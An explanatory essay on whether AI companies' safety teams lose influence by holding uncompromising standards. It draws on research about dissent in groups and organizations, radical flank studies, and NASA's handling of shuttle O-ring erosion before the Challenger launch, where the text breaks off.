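# Whether uncompromising safety standards cost AI safety teams their influence

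## The two arguments and how to test them

AI companies employ teams to find, measure or reduce the harm their own systems may do. "Safety team" is a general term for these groups, which go by names such as ethics, responsible AI, alignment and preparedness. A safety team usually tests models and recommends changes, while executives decide what to release. Its value therefore depends on its influence, meaning how much it changes the company's decisions. A team with a large budget and a well-known leader can still have very little influence.

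People on AI safety teams disagree about how firmly to hold to their standards. Some think that if a team refuses to compromise, colleagues learn to work around it and the company eventually breaks it up, so it protects nobody. Others think that a team that compromises to keep its place ends up approving the things it exists to stop.

Either side could have cited OpenAI in October 2026. The company had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the same weeks, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Maria Curi, Axios, 2026) described researchers at OpenAI and other frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable general models) as challenging executives and shaping company policy.

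### The sidelining argument

A safety team can lose its influence without being disbanded. Managers can sideline it by no longer inviting it to meetings, withholding the computing time it needs, or moving it under a less senior boss. One argument is that a team's strictness causes this sidelining.

1. A safety team without formal authority, meaning a written power to stop or delay a decision, depends on other people choosing to act on its advice.
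2. Their goodwill is limited. Each objection that delays a launch or makes someone's work harder uses up some of it.
3. A team with a strict position, a standard it will not lower in exchange for goodwill, access or a later concession, objects to small harms as well as large ones. It spends goodwill faster than it earns it.
4. Once the goodwill has gone, managers exclude the team, dissolve it or dismiss its members.
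5. An excluded team prevents nothing, including the large harms.

It follows that a team should save its objections for the launches that matter most.

At least one large company has a safety team without formal authority. Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that his team's role is advisory and that the chief executive can overrule it.

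The claim about limited goodwill is harder to check. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research imagines ten people who worry about catastrophic risk inside a company that mostly does not. They have little political capital, and their colleagues will roll back any measure that makes someone else's work harder. He advises them to choose measures that take few resources and require almost nothing of other teams, and to handle the complicated parts themselves. This is a thought experiment about a careless company, so it is only an informed guess. One reader, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected. If that is right, a safety team has to use up some goodwill and can only choose which measures to use it on.

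Neel Nanda, who leads a research team under Shah, gave a somewhat different reason for restraint on an earlier 80,000 Hours episode, in September 2025. Nanda wants safety staff to act as trusted technical advisers who call out scaremongering and also say when something is somewhat concerning. Otherwise, he thinks, nobody will listen when a serious danger turns up. His argument is more about information than goodwill. An executive who hears an objection to every launch can't tell from the objections which launch is the worst. A team could fix that by ranking its objections, without dropping any. Ranking would help much less if the problem is that colleagues are tired of being slowed down.

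### The erosion argument

Accommodation means accepting less than the team's own standard in order to preserve working relationships and a say in later decisions. The erosion argument is about what repeated accommodation does to the team.

1. To keep good relations, a team lets through a launch that falls short of its standard.
2. That launch becomes the new baseline. Product managers cite it as a precedent, and the team begins to compare later launches with it instead of with the original standard.
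3. Measured from the new baseline, the next shortfall looks small, so the team accepts that one too. Over many rounds the standard sinks a long way, which is called standard drift.
4. Members who stay want to go on doing the work, so they have a motive to believe that the concessions were sound. Members who cannot believe it leave.
5. In the end the team approves everything, and its approval makes the launches look safer than they are.

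On this view a team should refuse the first concession, even at some cost in goodwill.

Personal testimony supports the part about motives. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that for years he minimized colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that he could keep doing the work he loved. He was judging his own field and had no launch to approve, so his experience applies to safety teams only by analogy. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues there. Coxon said they had accepted that the race would go on and tried to do their own part of it as safely as they could. His account is closer to the situation of a safety team, but it describes a mood. Showing that a team's baseline slipped would require a record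 of its successive decisions. Bengio also grants that insiders have good reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks.

Yair Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) proposes a remedy meant to keep the benefits of staying. It argues that people can influence decisions far more from inside a company than from outside, and advises them to state their red lines publicly and explicitly before they join. They then can't quietly move those lines later, and they remain free to concede anything that doesn't cross them, as the sidelining argument recommends. They may still fail to keep to their red lines once they have a salary and colleagues they like.

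The two lists don't contradict each other. A strict team may lose its place, and a team that accommodates may lose its standard and then, after years of concessions, lose its place anyway. The disagreement is about which loss comes sooner and how much harm a team prevents in the meantime.

### Four meanings of "uncompromising"

People who call a safety team uncompromising may mean different things. The team may have a strict standard, meaning it tolerates little expected harm before it objects. It may object often, though this depends on the company as well as the team, since a careful company gives even demanding reviewers little to complain about. Its manner may be hostile, such as showing anger in meetings or accusing people of bad faith. Or it may go outside the company, to a journalist, a regulator or a third-party evaluator (an independent body that the company lets examine its models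 or records).

The sidelining argument is mostly about how often and in what manner a team objects, while the erosion argument is about whether it holds to its standard. A team could in principle avoid both problems by objecting once a year, politely and in private, and never giving way. This would require a company whose launches rarely fell below the team's standard.

The OpenAI dismissals show how the meanings get mixed up. One of the three people dismissed, Mikita Balesni, believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, which would make it a case about standards. Another, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. That could be a complaint about his manner or about going outside the company. According to ABC News, OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive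 information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. If OpenAI's account is right, the case is not evidence that high standards hurt safety teams.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. A company plans eight launches in a year. If the safety team didn't object to any of them, one would cause 10 units of harm, another 8, another 6, and the other five 2 each, for a total of 34. When the team wins an objection, it prevents all the harm from that launch.

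A strict team objects to all eight and wins 25% of the time, so on average it averts 0.25 × 34 = 8.5 units of harm. A selective team objects only to the worst three, which account for 24 of the 34 units. Because it objects rarely, it wins 60% of the time and averts 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 units on average. It knowingly lets the other 10 units through, but it would avert more harm than the strict team with any success rate above about 35%.

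Much of that lead comes from the uneven harms. If all eight launches carried 4 units of harm each, the strict team would avert 8 units and the selective team 7.2. The strict team also averts more if the harms are uneven but the selective team cannot tell in advance which launches are worst. Three launches picked at random from the original eight carry 12.75 units on average, so the selective team would avert 7.65, compared with the strict team's 8.5. Being selective averts more harm when a few launches are much worse than the rest and the team can identify them.

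Drift also changes the result. If the selective team drifts until it objects only to the worst launch, and still wins 60% of the time, it averts 6 units a year, less than the strict team does.

The company may also dissolve the strict team at the end of each year, with some fixed probability, and nobody then takes over its work. If the team's chance of surviving a year is *s*, it averts an average of 8.5 × (1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + *s*⁴) units of harm over five years. The company never dissolves the two selective teams used for comparison. One objects to the worst three launches every year. The other drifts, objecting to three launches in the first year, two in the second, one in the third and none after that, and averts 14.4 + 10.8 + 6 = 31.2 units in all.

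| Yearly chance that the company dissolves the strict team | Strict team, five years | Steady selective team | Drifting selective team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.5 | 72 | 31.2 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 72 | 31.2 |
| 20% | 28.6 | 72 | 31.2 |

The steady selective team comes out ahead in every case. The drifting team loses to a strict team that faces a 10% yearly risk and beats one that faces 20%. The two are equal at a risk between 15% and 16%. If the example runs for a sixth year, even the strict team at 20% retakes the lead, by 31.4 to 31.2, because a team that approves everything adds nothing however long it lasts.

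The risk of dissolution can also reverse the result when harms are equal. With 4 units of harm per launch, the selective team averts 36 units over five years. The strict team averts 40 if it is certain to survive, but fewer than 36 once its yearly risk of dissolution passes about 5%.

All of this assumes that the company dissolves the team because it is strict. If the company were equally likely to dissolve a strict team and a steady selective one, both totals would shrink by the same factor and the ranking from the one-year calculation would not change.

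### Why real cases mislead

That assumption is very hard to check from the outside. If a safety team argues with executives and is gone a year later, commercial pressure could have caused both events, even if the arguing looks like the obvious reason the team ended. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the penalty for falling behind is too great. A company under that pressure gives its safety team more to object to and has less reason to keep paying for one, so it might have dissolved a quiet team just as readily. The best check is to compare what happened to quieter teams in the same company at the same time.

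A team may also become confrontational because it has already lost its influence and has little left to protect. Anyone who reads only about the final quarrel will then mistake it for the cause of the decline. Dates help test this, because a reorganization planned before the quarrel is evidence that the quarrel didn't cause the decline.

The causes of apparent successes are just as hard to identify. Researchers told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI toward accepting regulation. A company spokesperson attributed the change to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. Top machine learning researchers are also extremely scarce, and a company that fears losing them has to listen. A safety team whose members could be replaced within a month might push in the same way and have no effect.

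Outsiders cannot tell the typical good outcome of accommodation from the typical bad one. If an adviser privately persuades an executive to delay a launch, the public sees a launch date and no dispute. The public sees the same thing if the adviser decides to let a bad launch go ahead. Nanda called Shah "very influential" in making DeepMind safer, largely through this advisory approach. His account is some evidence because he is an insider, but he is describing his own manager, and most of the decisions in question are private.

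Most public accounts of life in safety teams come from people who left, including Benton and Coxon. They left because they judged that staying was not worth it, and colleagues who judged otherwise have stronger reasons to keep quiet. People who speak up may be unusual even among those who leave. Shlegeris said in early 2025 that most of the people he had talked to who left AI companies over caution had not directly criticized those companies afterwards. Another participant in the same discussion counted around six who had strongly criticized OpenAI as they left. These accounts therefore overrepresent open conflict, and probably make strictness look more dangerous, and companies more hostile, than a full record would.

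### What each argument predicts

Despite these problems, the two arguments lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can sometimes observe.

| What to look for | If the sidelining argument is right | If the erosion argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Objections come first, then missed meetings, lost resources or dissolution | Concessions come first, then fewer and weaker objections |
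| Strict and accommodating teams in the same company | The strict team loses its place and the accommodating team keeps it | The accommodating team may keep its place, but it stops changing decisions |
| A serious danger after years of small concessions | The team objects, and executives listen | The team does not object, or gives way again |
| The standard a surviving team applies | Roughly constant | Lower after each round, without new evidence to justify the change |
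| Formal authority | A team with the power to stop a launch can be strict and survive | A team with the power gradually stops using it |

The clause about new evidence matters because a team should relax its standard when it learns that a danger is smaller than it feared. Lowering a standard counts as drift only when the team does it to avoid conflict or to meet a launch date.

Some outcomes count clearly against one of the arguments. If a company dissolves a safety team that had long accommodated it, the team's goodwill did not protect it, which is evidence against the sidelining argument. The erosion argument is weakened when a team that has let many small things go then stops a dangerous launch. A strict team being cut in a company-wide round of layoffs is weak evidence either way.

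Written policies are weak evidence for any of this. Organizations are prone to decoupling, a gap between their stated policy and what their staff do, so a demanding standard can stay on the website long after reviewers stop applying it. Better evidence is a launch that the company delayed, changed or cancelled on a safety team's advice, with some reason to think it would otherwise have gone ahead as planned.

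## Studies of people who dissent inside groups and organizations

The sidelining argument depends on the idea that a dissenter can run out of goodwill. Social psychologists have studied this idea since the 1950s, and they disagree about whether a dissenter gains more by fitting in first or by never giving way. Workplace researchers later studied what happens to employees who challenge their managers, and why some departments get their way more often than others. None of this research was about AI safety teams, but many of the studies are experiments, which can separate cause from effect, unlike the history of a dissolved team.

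### Earning credit before spending it

Edwin Hollander, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, supplied the theory behind fitting in before dissenting. *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) addresses how leaders can seem to follow their group's norms closely and yet be the people who change them. Hollander's answer was that they conform first and change the norms later. When a newcomer conforms and does good work, the other members accumulate favorable impressions, which Hollander called "idiosyncrasy credit". He defined its size by how far the person can depart from the group's expectations before the others apply sanctions. A person with plenty of credit can do things that would get a newcomer into trouble, but each departure uses some up, and when none is left the group no longer regards the person as a member.

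Besides conforming, members can earn credit through competence at the group's main work or through anything else the group values in a person, such as likability or status outside the group. A safety team whose researchers also help to make the models work better would therefore earn credit without conceding anything on safety. Hollander also thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same departure from the group's norms. If so, a new safety team loses more credit than an established one for the same objection.

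Hollander distinguished what a group expects of everyone from what it expects of the person in a particular role, and he thought that status gives much more freedom from the general expectations than from those of the role. In his example, a leader whose group wants innovation loses status by taking a passive, apparently safe course. A safety team's role is to find problems, so if colleagues sincerely expect it to do that, it should lose credit by staying silent. If they regard the team as a formality, each objection departs from what they expect, and the sidelining argument fits only companies of this second kind.

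The 1958 article presented only theory, which Hollander tested two years later in *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence*. Groups of four engineering students and a fifth member, who secretly worked for the experimenter, made 15 joint choices in a game with payoffs. The fifth member's advice was right on most rounds. He also broke the group's agreed procedures by speaking out of turn and questioning majority rule, from the start in some groups and only later in others. The groups took his advice more often as it kept proving right. They took it less often if he had broken the procedures early on, but breaking them after a period of following them reduced his influence little.

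The confederate never softened his advice about the game. Only his behavior toward the others varied, with him conforming in some groups and not in others. Of the four meanings of "uncompromising", the experiment is therefore about a dissenter's manner, and it gives no reason to think that lowering a standard would have gained him any influence. His competence was also unusually easy to see, because the payoff appeared after every round. When a company acts on a safety team's warning, the harm doesn't happen and nobody can be sure that it would have, so a safety team probably earns this sort of credit much more slowly than he did.

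### A minority that does not waver

The best-known evidence for never giving way comes from a color-naming task. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed 36 slides in various shades of blue to groups of six people, two of whom were confederates, and asked everyone to name the colors. The confederates called every slide green in some groups, and called 24 green and 12 blue in others.

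Moscovici and colleagues had 172 participants, who answered "green" 8.42% of the time (about three slides per person) when the confederates were consistent and 1.25% of the time (about half a slide) when the confederates were inconsistent. The consistent pair also changed how participants divided blue from green in a separate color discrimination test, so participants were doing more than going along in public.

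The finding counts against the view that inflexible people persuade nobody, but the effect was small, since more than nine in ten answers were still "blue". The confederates were also wrong, so consistency can persuade people even of a false view. The participants had no power to remove the two confederates, and as strangers who would part within the hour, they had no future meetings to exclude them from. The experiment therefore measures persuasion where retaliation isn't possible, while the argument that uncompromising safety teams get sidelined is mostly about retaliation.

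A follow-up by Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested whether people give way more readily when the dissenter is absent. A confederate called blue slides green, and the experimenters presented her to some participants as part of a minority and to others as part of a majority. Participants named the color of each slide and then the color of the afterimage they saw on a white screen. When she was presented as part of a minority, their judgments of the afterimage shifted, and the shift was larger after she had left. If safety teams have a similar effect, executives might absorb their views without giving them credit. But the result is shaky, because a series of attempted replications by Robin Martin, published in 1998, did not support the original explanation.

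### Comparing the two strategies

Robert Bray, Dennis Johnson and John Chilstrom compared the two approaches in *Social Influence by Group Members with Minority Opinions* (1982). They placed confederates in student discussion groups. Some followed Hollander's approach, agreeing with the group on the early topics before dissenting on a later one. Others followed Moscovici's and dissented throughout. Opinions shifted more in both sets of groups than in the control groups. Agreeing first worked better among men, while the two strategies worked about equally well among women.

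Steady dissent had some effect even when the dissenter had built up no credit, and early agreement did at least as well. The confederates who agreed first did so on other topics and held their position on the one the experimenters cared about, so the result doesn't support accommodation on the disputed issue itself. The matching policy for a safety team would be to help colleagues generously wherever it has no safety objection, and to hold firm where it does. Halberstadt's proposal of public red lines is similar. These experiments didn't test the different policy of letting a substandard launch through in the hope of stopping a worse one.

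A larger body of evidence suggests that minorities change thinking more than they change decisions. *Minority Influence* (1994), a meta-analysis by Wendy Wood, Sharon Lundgren and colleagues, statistically combined the results of 97 studies. Consistent minorities had more influence than others, as in the 1969 experiment. But minorities had the most influence when people gave answers that the minority would not see, on questions only indirectly related to its position. They had less influence when people had to side with them openly, apparently because people dislike being seen to agree with deviants.

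Delaying a launch at a safety team's request is a very open and direct form of agreement. These results suggest that a persistent safety team could change how engineers think about a whole class of risks and still fail to delay a particular release. If influence means changing what the company decides, the laboratory evidence that consistency helps dissenters is weaker than its reputation suggests.

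### Challenging a manager

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) studied people who can write bad performance reviews, which nobody in these laboratory groups could do. Researchers call trying to improve an organization by speaking up "voice" and leaving it "exit", a contrast that comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. Burris divided voice into challenging voice, which seeks to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them.

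He ran a field study and two experiments, which the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarizes:

- The field study used data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. Managers rated people who engaged in supportive voice more positively, and more often rated challengers as poor performers.
- In the first experiment, 45 MBA students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas.
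- In the second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a small bookstore chain would supply its new music department. Challenging voice again went with lower performance ratings and less support for the person's suggestions.

The restaurant results could arise because weak performers complain more, but that can't explain the result of the first experiment, where Burris controlled what the employee said. Together the studies are good evidence for the claim that objections use up goodwill, and also that objecting makes people less receptive to the objector's ideas as well as damaging the objector's reputation.

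These studies offer little evidence about how strict a team should be. Burris compared challenging with supporting, and a selective safety team still challenges people, only less often. To show that being selective helps a team keep its influence, a study would have to find that a tenth objection reduces influence more than a first, or that managers give a rare objection more weight. Burris's subjects also had ordinary jobs in which speaking up was optional. Managers may be more forgiving of someone whose job is to object, as Hollander's point about roles would suggest.

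Speaking up doesn't always end badly for the employee, either. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, noted that earlier research had found benefits and explained them by saying that people who speak up are usually trying to improve things. They thought the findings might disagree partly because studies had asked only the employee or only the manager, so they compared the two views.

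The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes a result that is harder to reconcile with advice to accommodate. The study concerns "prohibitive voice", which means raising a risk or objecting to how things are done, and is close to a safety team's daily work. The researchers expected employees with strong relationships with their leaders to raise more such objections, and expected the leaders to be more receptive. Charlice Hurst, one of the researchers, says, "Neither was true."

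If that holds generally, good relations are worth less than the sidelining argument assumes. A team might be easy to work with for years and then find that its one serious warning gets the same reception as anyone else's. However, the study looked at individual employees and their bosses, and a good relationship may protect a team's budget or existence even if it doesn't make anyone listen. Advice to "preserve the relationship" tends to confuse this protection with being listened to.

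### People with two loyalties

Many safety researchers want their company to do well and also think its work is dangerous. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described people in this position in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). Their "tempered radicals" are committed to their employer and also to a cause or community at odds with its culture, such as feminists in a male-dominated firm. They work through small wins, learn to speak the language of both the organization and their cause, and keep ties with outsiders who share their aims.

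Meyerson and Scully also described how such people drift away from their cause. A common plan is to keep quiet until promotion brings enough power to act. By then the person has spent years practicing the organization's way of talking and has a career to protect, and another promotion would always make acting safer. This is step 4 of the erosion argument, in which members come to believe in their own concessions, but it happens over a career instead of a series of launches. Small wins help prevent this drift because they require the person to keep acting on the cause. Ties outside the organization also help, because old friends notice changes that the person doesn't.

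The paper is an essay that draws on other research, interviews and its authors' own experience. It doesn't count how many tempered radicals gave up their cause or compare them with people who refused to compromise, so it makes the process believable but doesn't show how common it is. The remedy is also harder to apply in an AI company. A safety researcher can stay in touch with outside colleagues, but confidentiality rules may keep those colleagues from hearing about the decisions on which the researcher's standards would slip.

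### Ethics and compliance officers

Ethics and compliance officers have a job closer to a safety team's, since their employer pays them to tell other employees what they may not do. Large firms created many of these posts after scandals. *Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño and colleagues, 2014) is a grounded theory study of these officers, meaning that it developed its explanation from what people reported instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance. Most of the officers had been hired to help their organization deal with outside challenges to its legitimacy, but the officers' own legitimacy was in doubt inside the organization.

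This is how the officer experiences decoupling. The appointment alone gives the company much of what it wanted, because it reassures regulators and the public. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, says in the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017) that some managers find ethical questions harder to talk about and easier to ignore. She also says that the officers struggle to prove their worth. If more people call the ethics hotline, the program may be working, or there may be more misconduct.

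Safety teams have the same trouble with measurement, since a rise in reported problems can mean better testing or worse models. The study also suggests that an officer's standing depends partly on conditions in the organization that the officer may not control. A team that had little standing from the start can seem to have lost it by being difficult, especially to people who began paying attention only when the arguments started.

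More recent work by the same group gives a reason why tact may not be enough. *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officers impose ethical expectations on colleagues, who see them as a threat, and that the officers feel threatened in return. Burris's participants felt threatened by an employee who challenged them, whereas here the role itself provokes the feeling, so putting objection in the job description doesn't stop colleagues from feeling threatened. According to the paper, officers must learn to navigate this to succeed, which implies that some do.

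Of the people in these studies, the officers resemble safety teams most. But compliance officers, like risk officers in banks, can often point to a law that the company would be breaking, while a safety team more often has to rely on the company's own policy or a forecast of harm. Its position is therefore probably weaker than that of the officers Treviño and colleagues studied. Another limit is that the research deals with how officers gain acceptance, which is only a means to changing what the company does.

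### Where a department's power comes from

Goodwill may not be the main thing anyway. David Hickson, Bob Hinings and colleagues offered a different account in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). They thought that a unit gains power when other units depend on it, and that this happens under three conditions:

- It copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt the others' work. Facing uncertainty isn't enough, as the unit has to deal with it successfully.
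- The organization can't easily get the same service elsewhere.
- Its work is central, meaning that many other units rely on it and would soon have to stop without it.

Their stock example came from the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of French tobacco factories. Machine breakdowns were almost the only event that management couldn't plan for, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them far more power than their formal rank implied. In 1974 Hinings, Hickson and colleagues tested the theory on 28 departments in seven manufacturing companies. Coping with uncertainty was the best single predictor of a department's power, although all the conditions together explained more.

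Neither strictness nor agreeableness is on the list. On this theory, a demanding safety team would keep its place if the company needed its test results to sell to cautious customers or satisfy a regulator. A very accommodating team would be in danger if a third-party evaluator could supply the same results for less money. The theory also explains why formal authority matters so much. A company makes the safety team's work central when it requires the team's approval for launches. If the team only advises, launches can continue without its input.

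A unit gets power by coping with the uncertainties that trouble other units, and those may not be the ones the safety team exists to deal with. Executives worry about a model that embarrasses the company next week. A team that wanted influence could concentrate on such problems and gradually neglect harms that are remote or fall mostly on outsiders. It might never lower its standards for the work it still did. The erosion argument leaves out this kind of drift, because the team changes what it works on without making any visible concession.

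For *The Radical Flank Effect and Cross-occupational Collaboration for Technology Development*, Truelove and Kellogg (2016) spent 12 months observing a car-sharing company, which they called Transco, as power moved between its departments. Its engineers had been dominant while the firm was inventing its technology. Once rivals could buy similar technology, Transco's leaders turned to pricing, customer service and small improvements. The firm came to depend more on its marketers and less on its engineers, who lost power even though they had not become stricter or ruder. A safety team's decline may likewise result from a change in company strategy rather than from the team's behavior.

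### The radical flank effect

What happened next at Transco is an example of the radical flank effect, in which the presence of a more extreme group changes how people treat a moderate one. The extreme group can help the moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by discrediting everyone on their side. Sociologists first described the effect in social movements such as the American civil rights movement. Safety teams could benefit from it if strict critics outside the company make moderate staff inside it more acceptable to executives.

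Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics. Its agenda was either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals for food. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks with animal blood and sometimes advocating violence. The second experiment used the same design with climate groups.

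The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Its support was 3.94 when it used moderate tactics and 2.99 when it used radical ones.

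A radical agenda, by contrast, did not increase support for the moderate group in either experiment. If the result carries over to AI, critics who politely demand a complete halt to development might do little for the moderates inside. Conduct that people find objectionable would help the moderates, and the strictness of the critics' standard would hardly matter.

It is less clear whether the wider cause suffers. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for animal rights or climate policy in general. But *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reported six experiments in which extreme protest lowered support for the movement that used it, and in five of them it also lowered support for the movement's central cause. A safety team would gain little from looking moderate if executives had also become less supportive of safety.

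Other studies show how much the effect depends on circumstances. Dasch and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people but reduced support for the radicals in an American one with 455. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* describes a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which found that flanks can help or hurt moderates and that violence makes harm more likely. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026) analyzed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It found that a burst of coverage of the radical group Last Generation was associated with more support for the moderate Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, and with less support in comments at right-leaning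 outlets, though neither pattern lasted.

That last result matters for safety teams because executives who already think concern about AI risk is exaggerated may react like the right-leaning commenters and group the safety team with the company's outside critics. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledged that their design made a contrast more likely, since participants read about the two groups one after the other. Social Change Lab, which surveyed 1,415 people before and after a road-blocking campaign by the British group Just Stop Oil, thinks it plausible that the effect works best in large movements, where radicals and moderates are easy to tell apart. Inside a company, a product manager may not distinguish between the radicals and moderates who work on safety.

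In *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. A safety team could likewise distance itself from its company's more radical critics. It would give up little if it really disagreed with them, but if they were right, it would be helping the company to dismiss them.

These experiments and surveys are all about the public. Transco is more useful here because its radicals and moderates worked for the same employer and the outcome was a decision. Truelove and Kellogg distinguished the moderates in each department from the radicals, who wanted to impose or resist sweeping changes in how engineers worked. They followed 42 projects that needed an engineer and a marketer to cooperate. After three months the company announced poor quarterly results, and the radical marketers' interpretation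 of them convinced the moderate engineers that they could no longer resist every demand. The table shows how many projects each kind of pair launched.

| Engineer and marketer | First three months | Next nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Radical engineer, moderate marketer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Moderate engineer, radical marketer | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Both radical | 3 of 5 | 0 of 11 |

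The moderate marketers gained from this, going from 5 launches in 10 projects to 7 in 8, while the radical marketers went from 5 in 10 to none in 14. The marketing department's overall launch rate fell from half to about a third. A moderate safety team may benefit from a strict group elsewhere, but whatever only the strict group was asking for may be lost. That loss would outweigh the benefit if the strict group was the one pressing about the largest harms.

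The moderate engineers also had a reason to give way that executives at an AI company may lack. Transco's strategy already favored marketing, and the bad results made further change look likely whatever the engineers did, so they cooperated with moderates on the other side to avoid something worse. Executives would have the same motive only if they believed the strict side could win, perhaps through legislation or because researchers they could not replace might leave.

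## NASA's safety staff and the two shuttle accidents

NASA's records show what happens to a standard over many years, which laboratory studies can't do because their groups break up after an hour. The agency lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, with seven astronauts aboard each. Both investigations published dated accounts of the decisions that preceded each accident, which makes NASA the best-documented case of a standard drifting.

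### The O-ring record

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. If hot gas got past the primary ring, the secondary ring was supposed to stop it. NASA's 1977 requirements said that subsystems must be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

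A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. This could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two protest memos for his branch chief to sign. The commission found no reply to them.

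Marshall's managers accepted Ray's point in 1982, after more tests. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA waived the rule for it in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. The rings had already begun to burn by then. A manager who approved the waiver told the commission he had assumed the secondary ring would work most of the time.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
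|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, and kept flying |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far at 53°F | Hot gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
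| April 1985 | One primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring behind it had lost 0.032 | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision had some engineering support, though the margin was only about 5%. The 1985 decisions are harder to defend. In February Thiokol had predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion for the type of joint that failed in April. The actual erosion was more than twice that, so the calculation that had justified flying was wrong. Marshall blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure and raised the pressure, although its engineers knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. The joints between booster segments were damaged on one of the first nine shuttle flights, and on more than half of the flights after NASA raised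 the test pressure on those joints.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe return as a reason to lower the standard a little. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though the problem had not been fixed. When Rogers asked why, the engineer who had written the request said, "Because I was asked to do it."

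### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and in a teleconference that evening Bob Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty.

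During the break two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from the January 1985 flight, but neither persuaded them. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said that a management decision was needed and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers reversed the advice against launching. When they came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

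Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night the company was instead trying to prove that they were not ready, and it couldn't. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold mattered, and someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind the primary ring. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown a link with temperature, since damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

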